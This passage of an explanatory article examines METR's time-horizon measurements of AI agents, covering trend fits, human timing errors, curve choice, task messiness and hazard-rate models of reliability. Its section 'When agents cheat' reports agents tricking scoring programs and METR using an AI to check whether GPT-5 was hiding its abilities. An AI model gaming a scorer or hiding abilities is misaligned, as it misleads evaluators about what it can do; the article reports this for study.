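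After one year, the slowest of the three lines reaches tasks that take half a working week, and the fastest reaches tasks that take more than two working weeks. After two years, the slowest reaches 70 hours and the fastest about 1,600, or 40 working weeks. A forecast of when agents will manage month-long projects therefore depends heavily on which models the forecaster includes.

The starting date matters so much because progress between early 2023 and early 2024 was slow. On the newer suite, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November 2023 version has one of 3.6 minutes. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, reached about five minutes, which is half a doubling in 14 months. Over the next 18 months the horizon rose to 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5, which is six doublings, or one about every three months. A trend line that starts in 2024 is steeper than one that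 starts in 2023 because it leaves out most of the slow period.

The new task suite made the flat stretch of the trend flatter. On the original tasks, the two GPT-4 versions, released eight months apart, had horizons of 5.4 and 8.5 minutes, which looked like respectable progress. The new tasks lowered both horizons and raised those of the newest models, making the trend since 2023 steeper. METR describes progress over that period as 20% more rapid under the new suite. Compounded over a year, this means the horizon grows 6.9-fold instead of 4.6-fold. The seven-month doubling time barely changed, partly because its fit reuses the old values for the three oldest models.

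Errors in timing people are not the main cause of these problems. When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time by more than half.

METR also compared several types of trend for models released up to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line, on which the horizon would gain a fixed number of minutes each year, or a hyperbola, on which it would become infinite at a finite date. METR rejects an S-shaped trend too, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. It adds that a curve fitted before any slowdown can't reliably show where growth would level off, because tiny changes in the data would move the ceiling a long way. The comparison supports exponential growth over six years, but it can't settle whether the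 rate changed in 2024, because few later models were available.

The growth of reinforcement learning may explain a change of rate. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the horizon now grows about tenfold a year (doubling every 110 days), compared with about threefold before 2024 (every 230 days). The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing and companies can no longer multiply it without greatly raising their total bill. Bengio and colleagues likewise say that the improvements in reasoning during 2025 came largely without larger training runs. If this explanation is right, the fit since 2024 captures a temporary burst, and a long-range forecast based on it would be too high.

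### The models of 2026

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, about ten weeks after Claude Opus 4.5. METR first estimated its horizon at about 14 and a half hours, and the correction in March lowered this to about 12. Lee points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because too few tasks were hard enough for the model. Many people took the jump from Opus 4.5 as a sign that progress was accelerating.

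The interval is so wide that the result fits almost any of the trends. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, a doubling time of 196 days predicts about seven hours at Claude Opus 4.6's release date, and a doubling time of 89 days predicts a little over nine. Both predictions lie inside the interval and below the central estimate. These figures support Lee's conclusion that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artifact.

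The next record fell outside the range that METR could measure well. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and posted its warning about measurements above that length the same day. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, said the model completed some tasks that would take skilled people roughly 16 hours. This understates the result, because the curve for Claude Opus 4.5, which has a much shorter horizon, already predicts success on about a third of 16-hour tasks, compared with half for an agent with a 16-hour horizon.

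This result, a horizon of at least 16 hours, slightly favors the fastest of the three trends. Extended from Claude Opus 4.5 to 8 May 2026, the trend since 2019 predicts between nine and ten hours, the trend since 2023 about 13, and the trend since 2024 about 19. Using the corrected, lower figure for Claude Opus 4.5 would reduce all three predictions and so strengthen the case for the fastest trend. But the Claude Opus 4.5 figure also has a wide interval, and noise in either measurement could explain the gap between the result and the 13-hour prediction.

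METR's chart also leaves out some of the strongest agents. In early September 2026, it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. METR says it has limited capacity and tends to prioritize evaluations that inform assessments of risk from autonomous AI. A gap in the chart therefore doesn't mean progress paused, and the highest point on a given date may not belong to the best agent on the market.

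### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

METR needed harder tasks to extend its measurements because most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less, according to its February 2026 progress report. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added harder tasks and covers publicly available models whose abilities are relevant to AI research.

The horizon has kept growing exponentially on tasks that a program can score. Across the old and new suites, it reportedly doubles about every 3.6 months (110 days), or grows tenfold in a year. That is almost the same as METR's original-suite estimate for models since 2024, and much faster than the seven-month trend. The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted for 2026 or 2027 had evidently not arrived by then, at least on this kind of task. Newsroom America, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, says that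 the "original plot" showed a doubling every four months, but the March 2025 plot showed seven. Four months is closer to the later fits, and the two figures are easy to confuse because people call all of these plots the "METR chart".

The update also includes two tasks that depend on judgment, and agents did much worse on these. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers then scored. The designer must decide what is worth measuring and foresee how a model might pass without having the ability being tested, and no program can check whether those decisions are good. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

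The philosophy result is easier to interpret because it compares models with people on the same work. The result for the evaluation designs depends on how good a design had to be for METR's staff to call it "useful". A design that needed another round of revision would fail, just as a hopeless one would, and without designs by people scored in the same way, it's hard to say how far behind the models were. Both results still fit the way developers train agents. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue, because success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

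When MIT Technology Review asked about the update, computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. He said a fuller understanding would take much more work. Two tasks are too few to show whether judgment is improving at the same rate from a lower starting point or hardly improving at all. These possibilities would have very different consequences for automating research.

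### Other kinds of work

METR had already looked beyond its own suite in July 2025, when it studied fields such as mathematics, video, self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends but different horizons, and computer use was among the areas where agents lagged. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Two orders of magnitude below a two-hour horizon is 72 seconds, so an agent that often fixes bugs that would take a programmer two hours might still fail half the time at some chore that takes a person just over a minute.

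OpenAI's internal figures also show similar growth but at a different level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If success falls with task length about as steeply as it did for o3 on METR's suite, the agents' time horizon doubled every three to four months, close to METR's recent estimates. But in October the agents still failed slightly more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, five months after METR had put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more.

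## How far the time-horizon figures can be trusted

Critics had warned since 2025 that success on METR's tasks might not carry over to real work, and OpenAI's internal results suggest they were at least partly right. Some also think the horizons are wrong even for METR's own tasks, because of how it timed people, fitted the curves or scored the runs. METR has conceded much of this, and its own staff produced some of the most damaging evidence.

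### The people METR timed

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects to how METR recruited the engineers it timed on the HCAST tasks. The 140 engineers, who made 563 attempts, came mainly from METR employees' professional networks. Witkin estimates that a typical task's length is based on about three successful attempts, many of them by the same people, and he calls generalizing from such a sample "unscientific in the extreme".

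The narrow recruitment matters less than it might seem, because METR wants to know how long a skilled professional needs, not the average programmer. Alexander Barry, who wrote METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, estimated the error from having few attempts per task by comparing people who had completed the same task. He estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. For the geometric mean of three attempts, that factor drops to about 1.8. This is precise enough to distinguish a half-hour task from a four-hour one, but not from a 45-minute one.

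Witkin also finds it bizarre that METR paid people by the hour while measuring how long they took. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, with one bonus for succeeding and another for being the fastest. The success bonus was half the hourly rate times the average time people spent on the task, and the speed bonus was the full rate times that average. If a task takes people four hours on average, a contractor on $75 an hour earns an extra $75 by dawdling for an hour, but a $300 bonus for being the fastest. Someone with a good chance of winning that bonus has a reason to hurry, while someone who has fallen behind has a reason to slow down. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR describes the scheme as pushing its estimates towards a lower bound on human time. That is plausible for the quickest contractors, but the geometric mean includes the slower ones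 too.

METR ignores failed attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are and so makes agents look worse. ErnestScribbler, who reanalyzed METR's data on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, found that counting the failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would rise from 320 minutes to roughly 410 to 470.

METR thinks its task times probably overstate how long an expert needs, because the contractors it timed know much less about a task than professionals doing similar work in their own jobs. On problems from METR's own code, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If the same ratio held for the whole suite, Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes would be only 18 to 64 minutes of a maintainer's time. That estimate is probably too low, since METR compared the two groups on just a few problems and many of its tasks are self-contained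 exercises that nobody maintains. METR says a "two-hour task" means one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. The number is accurate on that definition, but a company whose own staff know the code should expect an agent to save them much less than two hours on such a task.

### Long tasks that nobody timed

METR often had no usable human time for a task and relied on an expert's estimate instead. The statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian put the share of such tasks at 29% of the 228 in Time Horizon 1.1. The share is far higher among the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, because METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them.

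Barry compared researchers' estimates of task length with the times people later took under timed conditions, and concluded that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Errors this large do not cancel out among the tasks listed as longest, because a disproportionate number of those tasks are overestimated. If many tasks really take eight hours, for example, researchers will put some of them at two hours and others at 30. An agent that solves the tasks listed at 30 hours then gets credit for longer work than it has done.

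Barry tried two corrections. He first capped every task at eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. He then used SIMEX, a technique that adds more random error to the human times, measures how much the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to estimate the horizon with no error. This cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. Barry puts little weight on the exact figure and cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The correction made no substantial difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5.

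ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons and doubling times to include the uncertainty in the human times. The horizons' confidence intervals widened by only 14%, presumably because an overestimate on one task partly offsets an underestimate on another. An error in the same direction on every task would have a much larger effect. If METR's contractors as a group differed from typical professionals by as much as one contractor differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon could then be anywhere from a little over two hours to about 12 hours.

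The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried, so even an error shared by all the time-horizon estimates would mainly shift the dates at which agents reached a given horizon. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about eight months of progress at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days.

METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger contractors. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data. If the people on the hard tasks worked twice as fast as those on the easy ones, the long tasks would look half as long as they should, and so would the horizons of the best agents. The reported horizon rose from five minutes for GPT-4o to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is six doublings in 18 months, or one every three months. Correcting for the bias would add a seventh doubling and shorten the doubling time to about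 2.6 months, so agents would have improved faster than METR reports. Overestimated lengths for the long tasks would have the opposite effect.

### The shape of the curve

In March 2026, METR removed a penalty that had made every fitted curve too flat. Barry explains that the penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, which made growth look slightly too fast. The largest correction, 20%, is about a third of a doubling, or one to two months of progress.

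The mistake led Barry to look for other weaknesses in the fit. He found that a logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. If the curve predicts 99.9% success and the agent manages 90%, that result is extremely improbable under the curve. Accommodating it flattens the whole curve, which then crosses the 50% line at a longer task length.

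Barry showed this by editing Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The edited record is strictly better than the real one, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. So an agent near the top of the suite can get a longer 50% horizon by failing easy tasks.

He also fitted 11 alternatives to METR's curve. Some allow for a small chance of failure on any task, some use a differently shaped curve, and some follow the data without assuming a shape. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Most of the new values stay within METR's published intervals, partly because those intervals are so wide.

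Of these fits, the one that best predicts results on unseen families of tasks gives every model the same slope. With a common slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two must grow at the same rate. Yet in METR's 2025 figures, the 50% horizon tripled between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 while the 80% horizon grew by only a third. This difference depends on slopes that METR estimated separately for each model, and Barry's test suggests that those estimates contain more noise than information. METR (2026) concedes that doing better on tasks an agent rarely completes can lower its 80% horizon, because the curve has too few parameters to fit both ends separately. Agents may still have improved more slowly at the 80% standard in 2025, but these curves are weak evidence for it.

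The choice of curve seems to matter less for ranking agents. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that people solve by programming, and compared the results with those from a curve on which success decays exponentially with the time people take to solve a problem. Both approaches ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper still treats a horizon as a summary of results on one benchmark that depends on the human times chosen and the kind of task.

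### Whether each doubling is an equal step

On METR's chart, the distance from three minutes to 30 minutes is the same as the distance from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks to test whether these equal distances represent equal amounts of progress.

METR assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes a person. An alternative analysis replaces that line with a flexible curve, the same for every model, that can be steep in some places and flat in others but can never fall. It estimates each task's difficulty from which models solved it. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is, on average, hardly harder for an AI than one that takes two minutes.

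METR's formula predicts that an agent with a two-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6 will succeed on 9% of 30-minute tasks. If those tasks are no harder for it than two-minute ones, it will succeed on about half. A slight improvement then raises its success rate above 50% on all tasks between two and 30 minutes long, and its horizon increases from two minutes to 30, which is almost four doublings. Going from 30 minutes to seven and a half hours is the same number of doublings but takes a much larger gain in ability.

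So equal doublings of the true horizon are not equal steps in ability. But METR's published horizons follow ability rather closely. Nguyen and Fithian also gave each model a single ability score based on its results across all tasks, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, METR's horizons match these scores almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons do. Because METR assumes a straight line, its horizons are in effect ability scores labelled in minutes. Equal distances on the chart represent roughly equal gains in the ability score, but the minutes are wrong in the flat stretch.

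The correction most affects models of the GPT-4 era, which have horizons of two to 15 minutes. Some of their corrected horizons lie outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the different fits nearly coincide, so METR's figures for the leading agents of 2025 change little. The paper also does not challenge the exponential growth, since the fits do not use release dates.

The finding matters more for future time horizons, because Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue for longer tasks. If month-long tasks happened to be little harder than week-long ones, an agent's horizon could jump from a week to a month without much change in the agent, and checks based on METR's formula would not reveal the cause.

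### Too few tasks at the top

To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR needs both tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't. Lee uses Claude Opus 4.6 to show how uncertain the estimate becomes when the suite runs out of tasks the agent can't do. METR's interval for that model is 5 to 66 hours, and the upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite.

The interval's width comes from the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the collection of tasks. For an agent in the middle of the range, every draw includes plenty of tasks on either side to constrain the curve, but for an agent near the top, the point where the curve falls depends on a handful of failures. If a draw omits most of them, the curve barely falls within the suite and crosses 50% far beyond its longest task. The lower end of the interval stays closer to the estimate because many shorter tasks still constrain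 the curve on that side.

Joel Becker, a METR researcher, told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the original estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about eight or 20. Running the agent more often on the same tasks would not make the estimate much more precise. According to Nguyen and Fithian, an agent's runs at a task all succeed or all fail 83% of the time, while METR's model predicts about 60% because it treats the runs as independent. Six or eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than the same number of attempts at different tasks.

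Barry found the same sensitivity when he left out the tasks that METR has made public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a few RE-Bench problems, including one that Claude Opus 4.6 passed on every run after Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed it.

A result like that could mean that a model had seen the answers in training. Witkin considers this a serious problem for the whole measurement, because 64 tasks in the complete HCAST set, about 34%, have public solutions. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the suite's public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Claude Opus 4.6 had memorized the RE-Bench ones. The RE-Bench tasks are optimization problems, and the model also does unusually well on other problems of that kind. Barry suspects that the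 drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter. His test addresses only part of Witkin's objection, because it excludes 28 of the suite's 157 HCAST tasks, a smaller share than Witkin counts as having public solutions.

Longer tasks would solve the problem in principle, but they are expensive to time. Lee calculates that a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to quit their jobs to take part. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks far longer than the originals, but Newsroom America describes the human completion times for these tasks as estimates. If that is right, the new suite can measure stronger agents, but their horizons depend even more on the kind of judgment that Barry found could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

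### Tidy tasks and untidy work

METR has always said that its tasks differ from real work. They are scored automatically and involve no other people, and few require the agent to make good use of a limited resource, such as a budget. To study the effect of such differences, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 "messiness" factors and rated every task of a minute or longer on them. A task is messier if, for example, it gives no clear feedback or the agent has to look for information that nobody has mentioned.

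The tasks in the suite are tidy. Their average messiness score is 3.2 out of 16 and none scores above 8, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Agents did worse on the messier tasks. Witkin points out that no model had a success rate above 30% on the messier half, and argues that METR should have made this its headline result because those tasks are closer to what software engineers do.

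Kwa and colleagues reply that the growth trend was similar, though noisier, in subsets of their tasks, including the messier ones. The 30% ceiling also dates from early 2025 and describes models that were surpassed long ago. But Witkin is right that the chart makes those models look better at an ordinary job than they would have been. Even the messier half of the tasks is neater than ordinary office work, so the models' true success rate at such work may have been even lower.

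In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart and forecasts built on it greatly overestimate how long a research task agents can complete in practice. In the OpenAI figures, success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

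Naam also argues that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. At 50% success, however, the horizon implied by the company's published rates grew at roughly METR's pace between March and October. There is strong evidence that agents manage shorter tasks at work than in METR's suite, but the evidence that they are also improving more slowly at work depends on which success rate and which months one uses.

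### Whether human time is the right scale

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis reject the vertical axis of METR's graph, which shows how long tasks take people. The time a person needs to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on the passage's length, while the time needed to answer a question depends on its wording, the reasoning involved, and what that person happens to know. Marcus and Davis doubt that an AI's success tracks any such mix of factors. They say one could probably assemble a set of counting and question-answering tasks that take people 30 seconds on average, and another that takes people 20 minutes, such that GPT-4 would get half of each right. If so, its published horizon of four minutes would merely reflect which tasks METR happened to choose.

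Marcus and Davis make a fair point about task selection, and METR accepts that a time horizon applies only to the kind of tasks it tested. But the time humans need for a task accounts for about 80% of the variation in agents' average success rates between tasks in METR's suite. Marcus and Davis do not explain this result, which would be very unlikely if the scale were arbitrary.

Nguyen and Fithian's objection is stronger outside software. They point to two studies in which human time predicted AI success poorly: METR's own attempt to extend the method to questions about videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues of a broad range of economically relevant tasks. When human time hardly helps to predict whether an agent will succeed, one can still calculate a 50% horizon, but it carries very little information. Marcus and Davis praise the care that went into METR's tasks and paper. Their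 sharpest criticism is of METR's blog and tweets, and of people who applied a result about software to cognition in general.

In May 2026, after METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, Marcus repeated in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the chart covers only software and that a 50% success rate is a low bar. He added that much of the recent advance probably comes from code interpreters, verification tools and better scaffolds, and less of it from larger models. This would matter for predicting the returns to building larger models, but it does not make the time horizons wrong, because METR measures a model and its scaffold together.

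### When agents cheat

Every time-horizon figure depends on knowing which runs really succeeded, and that became harder in 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning before the model's release. The review found many cases of cheating, but it also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be hiding its abilities.

Even when METR finds every run in which an agent tricked the scoring program, it has to decide how to treat those runs. Suppose an agent attempts a task six times, with two legitimate successes, two failures and two runs in which it tricked the program. Its success rate is 33% if METR counts the last two as failures, 50% if METR leaves them out, and 67% if METR counts them as successes.

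There is no obviously right way to score a run in which the agent cheats. The agent has not done the task, but it might have done it if it had been unable to cheat, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Leaving the run out assumes the agent would have done as well as in its other runs, which is too generous if it tends to cheat when it is stuck. Counting the run as a success measures whether the agent can satisfy the scoring program by any means.

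When the curve is shallow, a moderate change in success rates can produce a large change in the horizon. With Claude Opus 4.5's slope of about 0.41, going from 33% to 67% success on tasks of every length multiplies the horizon by about ten. METR's estimates of the 50% horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, varied even more. They were 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how one counts the model's cheating. Only the 11-hour estimate is in the range where METR considers its task suite reliable, and the other two are longer than any task in the suite. By early September 2026, METR had not added the model to its chart.

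### Level, trend and meaning

These objections affect the use of the figures in different ways. Some concern the level (the number of hours for a given agent), and others concern the trend (how fast that number grows). The rest concern what the number means, and would apply even if METR had measured it perfectly.

| Objection | Mainly affects | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors as a group faster or slower than typical professionals | Level | Up to a factor of 2.3 either way |
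| Failed human attempts left out | Level | Counting them raises horizons by 28–47% |
| Choice of curve | Level, above all at 80% success | 50% horizons up to 35% lower, 80% horizons up to twice as high |
| Noisy lengths for long tasks | Level of the strongest agents, and so the recent trend | Correcting for them could lower 50% horizons by anything from 0 to 60% |
| Too few hard tasks | Level of the strongest agents, and so the recent trend | 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 |
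| Cheating | Level of the strongest agents, and so the recent trend | 11 to over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Stronger contractors on harder tasks | Trend | Untested |
| Flat difficulty between two and 30 minutes | Meaning | Almost four doublings for little gain in ability |
| Contractors new to the code | Meaning | Five to 18 times a maintainer's time |
| Tidy tasks, almost all in software | Meaning | Varies with the work |

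If all the time horizons are too long or too short by a similar factor, that matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to give an agent a four-hour job, but less to forecasters. When METR introduced the measure, it argued that even a tenfold error in every horizon would shift the arrival of a given ability by only about two years. A tenfold difference is 3.3 doublings, which take about two years at seven months each. At the faster rate since 2024, they take ten months.

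The trend up to 2025 has held up well, but it is a less reliable guide to the future than the neat line suggests. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four kinds of trend to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four fit the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. The observations that could distinguish them come from the newest and strongest agents, whose horizons are the least certain.

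METR found similar trends in other fields, which is some evidence that the growth is not peculiar to its own task suite. Witkin, replying to a reader in Transformer, says those benchmarks have many of the same faults: annotators guessed many of the human completion times, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies tune their models aggressively for all of them. Benchmarks that share these faults could show the same growth even if agents were improving much more slowly at ordinary work.

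## Why success falls on longer tasks, and how repeatable it is

Agents that do well on short tasks often fail long ones. The usual explanation is that small errors compound, because each added step is another chance to fail. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a task that needs 100 correct steps in a row about 37% of the time (0.99^100).

The calculation assumes that every step carries the same risk of error, whatever happened before, and that a single error ruins the task. Real agents can break both assumptions. The agent that fixed the login bug first made an edit that crashed the program, then repaired it after a test failed. If an agent makes an error on one step in 100 but repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and the agent completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time. An agent that builds on its own mistakes will succeed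 less than 37% of the time.

The same arithmetic also has an optimistic side. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use it to calculate how many steps, H, an agent with step accuracy p can complete at a success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.5% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 138 steps, and at 99.9%, 693. Going from 99% to 99.5% looks like almost no progress on a test of short questions, but it doubles the length of task the agent can complete.

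### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to METR's data. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, measured length in human time instead of steps. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of making a fatal error in the next minute of the task, given none so far, is always the same. Success then declines with length in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

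S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and T50 is the agent's 50% horizon, which is its half-life in this model. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work just by repeating itself. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's part of a project, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

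The formula also gives the horizon at any other success rate. Setting S(t) equal to p and taking logarithms gives

t = T50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is 0.322 times the 50% horizon, or about a third of it. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

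Ord drew these curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fit roughly as well as METR's logistic curves, although his have one adjustable number instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole, and that agents are not very good at recovering.

The formula was fairly accurate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent of the time. METR's estimate of its 50% horizon was then 59 minutes, from which the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, against METR's 15. The formula was less accurate for later agents. It predicts 30 minutes for o3, against METR's 20, and 44 minutes for GPT-5, against METR's 25. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR originally estimated horizons of 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The formula predicts 93 minutes at 80%, more than three times METR's estimate.

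METR's curve fitting may explain some of this error. If the largest changes from Barry's alternative curves applied to Claude Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon would be 188 minutes and its 80% horizon would be 54 minutes. The half-life formula would then predict an 80% horizon of 60 minutes, which is close to 54. But all four predictions err in the same direction, which would be surprising if the hazard were constant.

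### A hazard that declines

Hamilton (2026) tested the constant hazard by fitting METR's data with a Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machine parts survive. It adds one number, k, to Ord's formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life formula. When k is above 1, the hazard rises over time, as it does for a part that wears out. When k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has got through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second hour than it was in the first. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest ones, and about 0.37 for the people METR had timed.

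Ord accepted the correction in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. His half-life formula overestimates agents' success rates on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon and underestimates them on longer ones.

Newer models have a much lower hazard overall, but Hamilton found no clear tendency for k to fall as models improved. He suggests that developers have made agents' fatal errors less frequent without giving agents the human ability to become less likely to make one as a task goes on. If he is right, people have an advantage on very long tasks that a longer 50% horizon alone won't remove.

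Ord had raised a less interesting explanation in a footnote to his first paper, which is that some tasks may be riskier per minute than others of the same length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 10 hours on the other half. It then completes about 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks, because it fails nearly all the risky tasks at either length and completes most of the safe ones. The hazard appears to decline steeply even though it is constant within every task. METR's scores can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because they record whether a run succeeded and not when the agent went wrong. The human curve is even harder to interpret because it also combines people with different levels of skill.

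Claude Opus 4.5 also shows that one can conclude little about a single agent. Ord expected it to have a low k, as humans do, because its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was only average. Hamilton instead estimated a k similar to those of the other agents. Ord was puzzled by this and suspected noise.

### Horizons at 99%

The choice of curve matters most at very high success rates. The table extends three curves from Claude Opus 4.5's original 50% horizon of 289 minutes. The 27-minute figure is METR's, and the rest are calculated from the formulas.

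| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 93 minutes | 44 minutes | 4 minutes | 10% |
| Declining hazard (k = 0.6) | 44 minutes | 13 minutes | 15 seconds | 24% |
| METR's logistic curve | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 7 seconds | 33% |

The three curves cross at 289 minutes, but the longest 99% horizon is almost 40 times the shortest. Even within one type of curve, small changes in the fit can greatly change the 99% horizon. Doubling the 80% horizon to 54 minutes, which is within the range of Barry's alternatives, would raise the logistic curve's 99% horizon from 7 seconds to 67 seconds.

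More careful fitting on the existing data won't show whether the Weibull or the logistic curve is right. Hamilton compared the two for 14 language models, and each fitted better for seven of them. The curves are almost identical where success is between 20% and 80%, and differ only at the extremes. Ord reports that the Weibull curve generally gives a 99% horizon about a twentieth as long as the logistic one. The table has them in the opposite order because METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5 was unusually flat. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve as the more plausible description of an agent at work, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart on very easy tasks could take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, whereas METR's suite has 228.

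METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. It would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. That number is about right, since an agent with a true success rate of 99% has only a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be broken. If 2% were, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would be zero.

Marcus thinks the missing figures are the ones that matter. Some commentators said Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's graph by solving nearly everything in the suite. Marcus replied that this was true only at a 50% success rate, and that the same tasks left plenty of room for improvement at 80% and even more at 95%. METR partly agrees, saying that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

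Whether 50% is too low depends on what happens to the agent's output. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish agents that assist a person from agents that replace one. A programmer reviews a coding assistant's work before using it, so a failed attempt wastes some time, whereas a refund issued by a customer-service agent takes effect immediately. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a good assistant but unacceptable on its own. Marcus's objection is therefore strong for unattended work but weaker for software, where tests often catch failures with little effort.

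### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues studied what happens during a run, which curves fitted to passes and failures can't show. They used a task so simple that poor planning or missing knowledge could not explain a model's failures. They gave the model a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total.

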